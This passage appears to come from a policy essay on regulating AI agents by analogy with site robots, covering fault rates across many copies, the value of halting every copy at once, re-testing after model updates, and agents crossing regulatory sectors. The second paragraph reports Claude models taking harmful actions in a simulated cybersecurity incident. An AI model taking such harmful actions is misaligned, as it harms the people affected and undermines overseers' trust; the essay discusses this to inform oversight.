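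Developers can also copy agents freely. Suppose a fault shows up once in every 10,000 tasks. A robot that does 20 tasks a day would show it about once every 500 days, but 5,000 copies of an agent working at the same rate would show it about ten times a day. Rules that respond to the first accident would come too late. However, a developer that finds the fault can correct or stop every copy within hours, which no one can do with the habits of 5,000 human drivers. The most useful duty to borrow is therefore to keep the ability to halt every unit at once. That would be only one feature of a scheme for site robots, but it might be the central one for agents.

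Software updates already cause trouble for the leased robot, and they matter more for an agent, which is entirely software. The four cybersecurity incidents involved four different Claude models. In a simulated version of one incident, Anthropic found that two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than the model originally involved, though still at concerning rates. An auditor's finding about one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, and developers release successors every few months. Permission would have to lapse whenever the model changes, or the change would at least have to trigger new tests. A firm that buys an agent through a vendor depends on the vendor to announce the change, which a contract can require.

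The hardest difference is that a general agent crosses sectors within one task, while a drone keeps to one kind of work. When the tower's agent rescued the schedule, it dealt with workplace safety, aviation, personal data and the public highway in perhaps four minutes. The worksite approach divides hazards into kinds and gives each kind to specialists. This can cope with a few handovers between specialists, such as when a drone lifts off, but an agent's work needs a new one at almost every step. Agreements between regulators cannot cover them all, so hazards have to be divided earlier, when the contractor decides which systems the agent may change without asking anyone.
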